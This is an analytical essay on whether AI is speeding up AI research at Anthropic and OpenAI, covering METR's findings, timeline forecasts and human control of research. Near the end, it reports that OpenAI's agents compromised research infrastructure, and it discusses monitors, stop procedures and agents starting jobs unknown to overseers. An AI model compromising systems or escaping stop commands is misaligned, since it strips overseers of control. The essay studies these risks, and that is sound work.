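METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

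The main public evidence is AECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only corrected the error, and 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If rivals' scores exaggerated how good their models were before October 2025, including them makes the earlier trend look too steep and the acceleration too small. In that case, 1.9 would be the better figure, at least for Anthropic.

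The unreleased models matter a lot for the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump combined with a smaller change in slope still fits the data well. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was about 1.6 times the earlier one. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same models, so they add less information than separate models would. The error bars are large, and only a few points come after the break.

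### Did Anthropic just reach the reasoning speed-up later?

The most serious alternative explanation comes from the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards). The industry's acceleration in 2024 happened mainly at OpenAI, whose models dominated the top of the index for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when the slope of their scores also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and the best score in the industry did not speed up a second time to reach four times its original rate. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same gain from large-scale training of reasoning models that OpenAI saw a year or so earlier.

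This would explain why METR's estimate is lower for the industry than for Anthropic. Anthropic already had a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but it could have taken longer to make the training work at a large scale.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing during the old trend, so it could make the line steeper only by growing faster than before. METR had Anthropic's own compute figures, broken down by type of training. METR should also have been able to tell from these whether Anthropic had moved compute into reinforcement learning, but the public can't see how it dealt with that possibility.

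METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher it quotes preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Of the 11 researchers quoted, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, including one who called it the biggest factor. Better training methods and new staff could have started the acceleration, and AI could have kept it going.

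### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). By Greenblatt's conversion, in which two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, research would have to go about twice as fast to produce that speedup. This would require an uplift of about 3.7 if the supply of chips for experiments is no larger than it would have been anyway.

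Cotra's estimate is higher. Assuming labour and experiment compute are equally important, she calculates that AI would need to speed up researchers' work four- to ninefold to double the overall pace. The required speedup might now be about tenfold, because months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, but earlier reports of this kind were probably too high. Kwa's central estimate, based on the company's code output, was only about 2.5-fold, but it covers the second quarter of 2026, before METR's visit.

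An increase in experiment compute could explain part of the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Suppose both labour and experiment compute grow by a factor *K* beyond what they would have been. In Greenblatt's formula, research then goes

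*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

times as fast. An uplift of only about 2 would be enough for research to go twice as fast, which is easier to reconcile with Kwa's figure. Labour would deserve 55% of the credit, so AI's share of the whole acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of how it used them. Experiments also compete for chips with training and serving customers. But the argument shows that METR's 80% is ambiguous. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was the original cause, and METR may have counted the whole effect as AI's. Forecasters still need to separate AI's direct contribution from that of the extra chips, because if each round of the feedback loop requires more chips, the chip supply limits how fast the loop can run.

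### Signs of a bottleneck

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz says METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind these conclusions.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding rules out the strictest views of how much compute limits progress. If labour sped up progress about twofold without faster growth in compute, experiments could not have limited progress as tightly as some economists believed. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort. Anthropic would already be at that ceiling, yet METR saw nothing that would stop further gains.

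Davidson's inference depends on Tadepalli being wrong. If experiment compute grew along with labour, the doubling is little evidence that labour can replace chips. Davidson still considers a compute bottleneck plausible somewhat later, especially if some algorithms only work at larger scales. He changed his view on this point only slightly, and changed it more on how much each gain in capability adds to research labour.

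### One company, and mostly unpublished evidence

Anthropic's redactions left METR's main conclusions in place but removed most of the key evidence for them. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That protects readers from being misled about what is missing, but they can't judge whether the missing evidence supports 80% rather than, say, 40%. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to weigh it.

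Anthropic's own estimate points the same way. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly said AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In a confidential version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two estimates are not independent, since both come from Anthropic's data.

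*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want investors to see rapid progress. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling on the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration brings more scrutiny. It is hard to say which way these motives would have influenced the redactions.

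The result is also weak evidence about messier work. AECI combines benchmarks, and METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. AI companies can train their models most easily on such tasks, so the pace of progress on them could double while the pace in research judgement hardly changed. Even for these tasks, measurement is becoming harder, as Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November results.

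### A higher pace or a rising one

Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, the pace might not keep rising. If AI made researchers several times as productive and then stopped improving as a research tool, progress would speed up, but researchers would also use up the easier ideas faster, and the pace would gradually fall back towards its old level. Cotra points out that, without faster growth in compute, even holding a doubled pace requires uplift to keep growing. In a compounding loop, uplift grows fast enough for the pace to keep rising.

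The published scores are not yet enough to tell whether the slope is steady or rising. METR's trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year. The table shows what would happen from now on if that pace held and if it instead doubled every year.

| Months from now | Points gained at a steady pace | Points gained if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 17 |
| 9 | 22 | 29 |
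| 12 | 29 | 42 |

The uncertainty intervals on Epoch AI's index were mostly between 3 and 8 points wide for the top models of late 2025. After six months, the gap between the two paths would be hard to see in any one model's score. After a year it would be obvious, but one unusually large model could also cause such a gap, as may have happened with Mythos Preview.

There may already be hints that the slope is rising. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. But a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration also makes the slope rise for a while before it levels off. A better test would measure how much each new model adds to research effort, as METR's pilot with two Claude models began to do.

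OpenAI offers another test. It already got a speed-up from reasoning models in 2024, so late adoption of them can't explain a second one. Its researchers now use agents at least as heavily as many at Anthropic did when the speed-up METR found there began. If AI help caused that speed-up, OpenAI's models should show a second one too, beyond what faster growth in training or experiment compute would explain. If OpenAI's scores keep following the trend they have been on since 2024, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more likely.

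## How the loop changes forecasts

Suppose AI would take six years at the old pace of progress to reach some milestone, such as doing AI research without people. If the pace has doubled and stays doubled, the milestone is three years away. If the pace starts out doubled and then doubles again every year, the milestone is about 1.6 years away.

On the second path, *T* years bring as much progress as 2(2^*T* − 1)/ln 2 years at the old pace. The table applies this formula to nearer and more distant milestones.

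| Years away at the old pace | Years at a steady doubled pace | Years if the pace starts doubled and doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 12 | 3.2 |

The steady and compounding paths differ by about a month for a milestone one year away at the old pace, and by almost nine years for one 24 years away. Compounding also makes a forecast less sensitive to how much work remains. If a milestone turns out to be 12 years away at the old pace instead of six, the steady path takes three years longer, but the compounding path takes only nine months longer. The speed-up could fade. If the extra speed halved every year, the six-year milestone would take about 4.6 years.

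Forecasters disagree most about whether the speed-up compounds. According to 80,000 Hours, those who expect a fast takeoff think better software will drive an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those who expect a slower takeoff, often economists, put more weight on chips and robots and expect the acceleration to take 5 to 20 years.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed a researcher from each side of the debate. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, software improvements on a fixed stock of chips would produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil said this was probably their biggest disagreement.

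### AI 2027

The best-known forecast built around the loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes in detail how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during that year.

The overall timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). When it was published in April 2025, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that can do almost everything, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 likelier than any other year and still think such AI will probably arrive after it.

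The first milestone in the forecast was the "superhuman coder", an AI that gets as much done as a company would with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. The later milestones were the superhuman AI researcher and, eventually, superintelligence.

To estimate how long each step would take, the team first estimated how long human researchers would need without AI. They then estimated how many times faster research would go with the AI available at the start and at the end of the step, which they called the "progress multiplier". If people would need two years and the multiplier rises from 4 to 16 during the step, the step takes about three months. With the team's median settings, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

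The forecast for the first milestone also assumed that AI would speed up research. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this part had a serious flaw, because the team had unknowingly assumed that software progress never gets harder. Under that assumption, if AI doubled the speed of software research and then stopped improving, software would keep growing twice as fast forever. This amounts to setting β to zero in Jones's equation.

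### Less help at first, and a later date

The AI Futures Model replaced the earlier calculations in December 2025. Older models included the loop by dividing research into many tasks and estimating how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing them all. The AI Futures Model instead tracks coding skill, which determines how quickly a company can run experiments, and research taste, which determines how much it learns from each one.

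The model calculates how fast software improves from inputs that include the company's staff, its chips and how good AI is at both skills. Software multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how good the next AI is at both skills. The team extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding. Only some of the model's values come from data, and the rest are guesses.

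The forecast has three stages:

- The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers' taste and makes them all unnecessary.
- In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of room to improve.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, or in September 2028 if the time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate. The new model's forecast was December 2031, about three to five years later.

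About two of the five years between the January 2027 and December 2031 forecasts come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The estimate is lower partly because it corrects for software progress getting harder. The old model also overestimated the speedup from partly capable AI. If a superhuman coder made research 25 times as fast, the model assumed that an AI halfway there would already make it 5 times as fast. About half of this overestimate came from a programming error and half from an optimistic choice of method.

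Another year comes from counting experiment compute as a separate input, which reduces what extra labour alone can achieve. The other two come from slower expected growth in companies' chips and staff, and from new estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows. About three of the five years therefore come from a weaker feedback loop.

Small early speed-ups have a large effect because they apply to most of the remaining work. Work that would take six years at the old pace takes four years at 1.5 times that pace and two years at three times. METR's first trial supports the more cautious view of AI's effect in early 2025, since AI slowed down the developers who took part.

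The new model also made a fast takeoff less likely. The team asked whether better research taste alone could keep shortening the time it takes research speed to double. In the median case, each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take almost four years, compared with about 17 months under the old ratio, where each doubling took 0.7 times as long as the last. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings got shorter. More chips and better coding also speed up the takeoff in the full model. Allowing for things the model leaves out, Lifland put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

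### How the dates moved forward again

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 in the winter to mid-2028 by April. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070, so his median alone gives little idea of how late he thinks the automated coder could arrive.

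The August update added a simpler method based on coding uplift. It assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would bring an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028.

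The method's accuracy depends on its estimate of current uplift. If uplift in August was 1.2, about what METR measured among the returning developers in its follow-up trial, the same calculation gives spring 2029. The growth rate is also uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling about every two months, or every 3.5 months after the team corrected for Claude Mythos Preview's unusual jump. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring the date forward to November 2027. The surveys are a weak basis for a growth rate because Anthropic changed its questions between them.

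METR then found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and Lifland and colleagues used this finding to derive their 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest progress of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

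They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation follows its trend | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
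| The full model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method is the most informative because it gives a date of 2027 even if the speed-up doesn't compound. On this view, AI is so close to the milestone that a faster but steady pace is enough to reach it by then.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. The last method also keeps only the simulations that match an observation that had less than a 4% chance under the model. Such a low probability may mean that the observation is wrong or the model is badly built, but the method assumes that both are sound. The simulations it keeps are the rare ones in which AI sped up research unusually early. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

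The calculation also depends on how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. If labour accounts for only 44% of it, as in Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute, AI's direct contribution falls from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.4.

### What might follow full automation

In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimated that a software-driven explosion would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten, according to 80,000 Hours. His estimate applies once AI can do all the research.

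According to 80,000 Hours, if the number of AI systems that the same chips can run keeps growing about threefold a year, 10 million digital workers would become about 270 million in three years, and each would also be more capable.

An average pace of 3 for a year is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests, and not far above the doubled pace at Anthropic, where people still direct the research. But the two figures use different baselines, and Davidson's covers only software. An explosion would also add to any progress the loop had brought before full automation.

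Forethought's estimate does not include a date for full automation. Davidson treats the date and the explosion as separate questions, and the evidence from Anthropic changed his view of the date more. By his reasoning about the explosion, people who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up should raise their estimates of both the returns to research and the chance of an explosion. If research effort rose less than METR believes, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected. This holds only if the faster progress is real and did not come from extra chips.

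### How AI 2027 compares with events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

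If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The team raised the 65% figure to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

An average like this can hide a shortfall in uplift, the quantity that matters most for the loop. A critic quoted in Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, pointed out that by the team's own estimate uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. The 65% mostly reflected things such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A team member replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful to customers, but much weaker evidence that it speeds up AI research.

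By November the comparison had reversed. Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of AI 2027, which means the scenario did not reach a factor of 1.7 until about April 2027. Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

This claim is about one quantity at one company, so it does not show that AI as a whole is ahead of the scenario. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up is also wide enough to remove the lead or make it much larger. The length of task that AI can do in practice appears to be far behind the scenario. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths in AI 2027 are 111 times OpenAI's own figures and 114 times Google's.

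Both comparisons could be correct. An agent that reliably does one-hour tasks can speed up research a lot if a researcher has hundreds of such tasks to hand over, even if the agent fails at month-long projects. But AI 2027 describes AI taking over the research itself during 2027, and long projects are a large part of research. If Naam's gap persists, the speed-up will probably stop well short of full automation.

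### The current range of forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target deserves some weight because OpenAI met its earlier goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026, although OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern. Companies also have reasons to set ambitious targets.

In May 2026, Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. His main reason was that AI could already do most of the engineering. He noted, as weak evidence against his view, that AI had produced no insight comparable to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo ten years earlier. He expected a first demonstration within a year or two, on a small model because the largest ones cost far more and take many people's work.

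The mathematical results of the autumn have weakened that objection. They also changed the forecast of Patel (2026), who would have said earlier that year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

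Patel points out that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, though it could not ask deep new questions. He thinks this problem-solving ability is worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, but AI companies want methods that work, and they can measure whether a method makes training more efficient.

One critic objected that choosing the right measure is most of the work. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods also tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it turned out to work well for many other tasks.

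Patel also paid for a study of why the main training run has become more efficient since 2019. Better data explained more of the gain than better model designs did, but the data improved mostly through filtering and synthetic generation, which AI researchers do themselves. This is a good answer to the worry that progress depends on experts from other fields, at least for that stage of training, but it doesn't address the cost of experiments.

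Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, because he doesn't think the evidence shows that the software loop can continue for long on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo's 2027 date is for automating AI research, a much narrower milestone, so comparing the two dates exaggerates their disagreement. Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot, including the need for a plan even at the lower probability.

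A forecast like Erdil's combines two possible futures. If the loop is strong, very capable AI arrives within a few years. If it is weak, progress depends on chips, data and slower changes in the economy, and could take decades. A median of 2040 is compatible with a real chance of both, so it does not mean that little will happen before the late 2030s.

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual. He now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This needn't contradict his earlier view, which was about whether weaker systems would have large effects first. A takeoff that is gradual in that sense can still be fast and begin soon.

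In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also thinks many people who changed their minds after METR's assessment should have done so months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting much the same thing. That criticism is partly fair, but METR had access to data that outsiders lacked and less reason to exaggerate than the companies.

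### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic does not give a date. *When AI builds itself* instead describes three ways the trend could continue, and each would leave different signs.

In the first scenario, progress stalls. The rapid growth so far could be the early part of an S-shaped curve that is about to flatten. Good research judgement might not come from more data and compute, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea as important as the Transformer. Chips or electricity could also run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve.

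The clearest sign of a stall would be scores flattening at several companies at once while their training compute was still growing. One company falling behind would be weak evidence. If compute growth slowed first, it would suggest a shortage of chips or power rather than a limit to the methods. AI would keep changing other work even during a stall. In its first weeks, a security project using Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could fix them.

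In the second future, AI does most of the development work and its gains build on each other, while people still choose research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future, and imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

This future would be consistent with a pace of progress that keeps rising while delays shift to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and choosing between projects. Hiring another good researcher would still noticeably speed up the company. But "compounding" gains could come from a loop above or below the threshold, because even a loop below it speeds up for a while.

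In the third future, AI designs and builds its own successors, and people mostly check its work. The pace of AI development would then depend on the supply of chips and how efficiently AI used them. Hiring more researchers would make almost no difference. Daily life might change much more slowly, because drug trials and elections would still take time.

AI choosing experiments over a whole project as well as the best researchers do would be a better sign that this had begun than high benchmark scores, which would not be enough on their own. It would probably happen first on small models, as Clark expects. A company could test for it by giving two sets of projects the same chips and agents, with people directing only one set. If the projects without human direction did just as well, including at choosing what to study next, human direction would no longer be adding much.

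## Which decisions people still make, and the rules meant to protect them

For now, human direction adds a lot, though much more in some parts of AI research than in others. Epoch AI divides the work into six phases, which OpenAI uses to sort what its agents produce. The last column of the table roughly summarizes the evidence from the companies and METR.

| Phase | What it includes | Who does it now |
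|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and chips | People |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | People, with suggestions from AI |
| Build | Code and datasets | Mostly agents |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware and serving | Agents for routine monitoring and repairs, people for harder failures |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, released products and outside research | AI for charts and first readings, people for judging what a result means |
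| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status updates and decisions | Both |

AI has some part in nearly every phase of AI research. Chan and colleagues note that Google reports using it in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. The exception at OpenAI is high-level planning, which makes up a minimal share of its agents' output.

The later phases still need people. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. People intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI did not report what these interventions were. They may have been as simple as telling an agent where to find a file, or they may have required the judgement to see that an experiment rested on a wrong assumption, which could make the work worthless.

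### Direction, approval and the power to stop

People control research by setting its direction, approving its results and stopping it when something goes wrong. A company can keep one of these powers and lose another. An engineer who asks an agent to reduce a model's memory use has set the direction. If the engineer merges the agent's change without reading it, nobody has really approved the result. If the agent has started forty other jobs that the engineer doesn't know about, telling it to stop may not stop those jobs.

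According to OpenAI, its people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But if an agent proposes and ranks three projects and a manager picks one, the manager has formal authority over the decision but makes only the last part of it.

People have kept the decisions partly because handing them over would save little time. If a project takes 100 hours and people spend five of them deciding what to do, having AI make those decisions instantly would shorten the project only to 95 hours. But if agents had already cut the other 95 hours to five, deciding would take half of the remaining ten hours, and handing it over would double the project's speed. The speedup from automating a step depends on its share of the total time (Amdahl's law), so the temptation to hand over decisions is strongest late in the loop, when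 AI already does nearly everything else.

### Is research taste a lasting advantage?

The other reason people still make these decisions is that they are better at them. In tests of research judgement, AI has been weakest when it had to work out for itself what counts as success.

This advantage could last because good feedback on large decisions is rare. A company makes only a few decisions a year about its largest training runs, and it never finds out how the options it rejected would have turned out.

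By contrast, a company runs huge numbers of small experiments, and each can leave a record of what somebody expected and what happened. Those records are good material for training a model to predict results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI can already outdo human experts at some of these predictions. Researchers presumably develop a feel for large projects by working on many smaller ones, and an AI might do the same. Research taste therefore looks more like a skill AI will acquire late than a lasting human advantage, though nobody has shown that an AI's taste carries over from small experiments to the largest ones.

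Taste helps predict which experiments will work, but even perfect taste would settle only part of the question of who should decide. Whether to build a system that can attack computer networks, or how much risk to accept for faster progress, also depends on what people want. OpenAI writes that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". If people keep control only because AI is worse at deciding, they will lose it when AI gets better, unless companies or governments have chosen to keep them in control.

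### A proposal to keep people in the loop

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, want developers to make that choice early. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that developers should train AI specifically to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiments, so that the human researchers improve along with the models, rather than aim for AI that improves itself. This is close to Engelbart's bootstrapping, with an AI as the tool. Weston and Foerster expect this approach to be safer and faster than leaving people out.

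If keeping people involved really does make research faster, companies have no reason to resist it. There is a little evidence that it does, since the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment progressed more slowly when people did not give them different starting directions. But the advantage may not last. For some years, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but programs eventually became so strong that the person added almost nothing.

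Once the person mainly adds delay, a company that keeps people involved is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October share prospectus to mean that "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning about rivals is weaker evidence than the plan. Still, a company with that plan would find it hard to keep people in a step they only slow down.

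### What happened when OpenAI stopped

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to use its power to stop some of its training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

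The pause sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of what still went to Astra, the company's newest model, was for testing the safety and security improvements.

A narrower restriction had less effect on the total number of chips allocated. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and from then on allowed work with it only in more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

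These percentages imply that the other models were already using about three times as many chips as Astra. If Astra started with 100 chips and the others with 293, Astra lost 59 and the others gained 50. The total fell by only about 2%, from 393 to 384.

The 85% may overstate how much compute moved because of the new rule, since the figures cover one week of reinforcement learning and some of the other work may have been recovering from the July restrictions anyway. But OpenAI also heard from researchers who had found other work for compute they could no longer use for Astra, and chips are too expensive to leave idle.

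OpenAI did lose something through the restriction, since researchers would presumably have already been using those chips for the other models if that work had been just as valuable. But work on a weaker model can still speed up the loop, because a training method discovered there may also work on a stronger one. August was also the month when experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record. Restricting one model limits the harm that model can do, but it may hardly slow the research.

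OpenAI has since written a procedure for stopping smaller pieces of work. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

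This rule is better than one that requires proof of danger, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But it is still slow compared with the agents, which could do several hours' worth of human work before anyone stops them. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and a less careful rival could skip it.

### Anthropic's factor-of-two test

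Deciding whether to stop is harder when nothing has gone wrong and progress is just getting faster. Companies have set thresholds for this situation, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

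Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a lower threshold for speed. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also meets it, with people still in their jobs, if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which the policy defines by three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest period it has seen without such help. That period must cover at least three generations of models.
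- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If chips and algorithms together normally increase effective compute 9-fold a year, doubling the pace would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that making researchers twice as productive is not enough, after readers had found the earlier wording ambiguous. By Greenblatt's conversion, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 5.3.

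Comparing progress with the fastest earlier period could make the test much stricter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic was fairly confident its 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI. If that faster progress lasted three generations before AI's help became significant, Anthropic would have to double the new pace, not the old one.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two as of 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Yet Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR's complaint was partly about wording. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would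 have been more informative than "less than two", with one indicator at 1.97.

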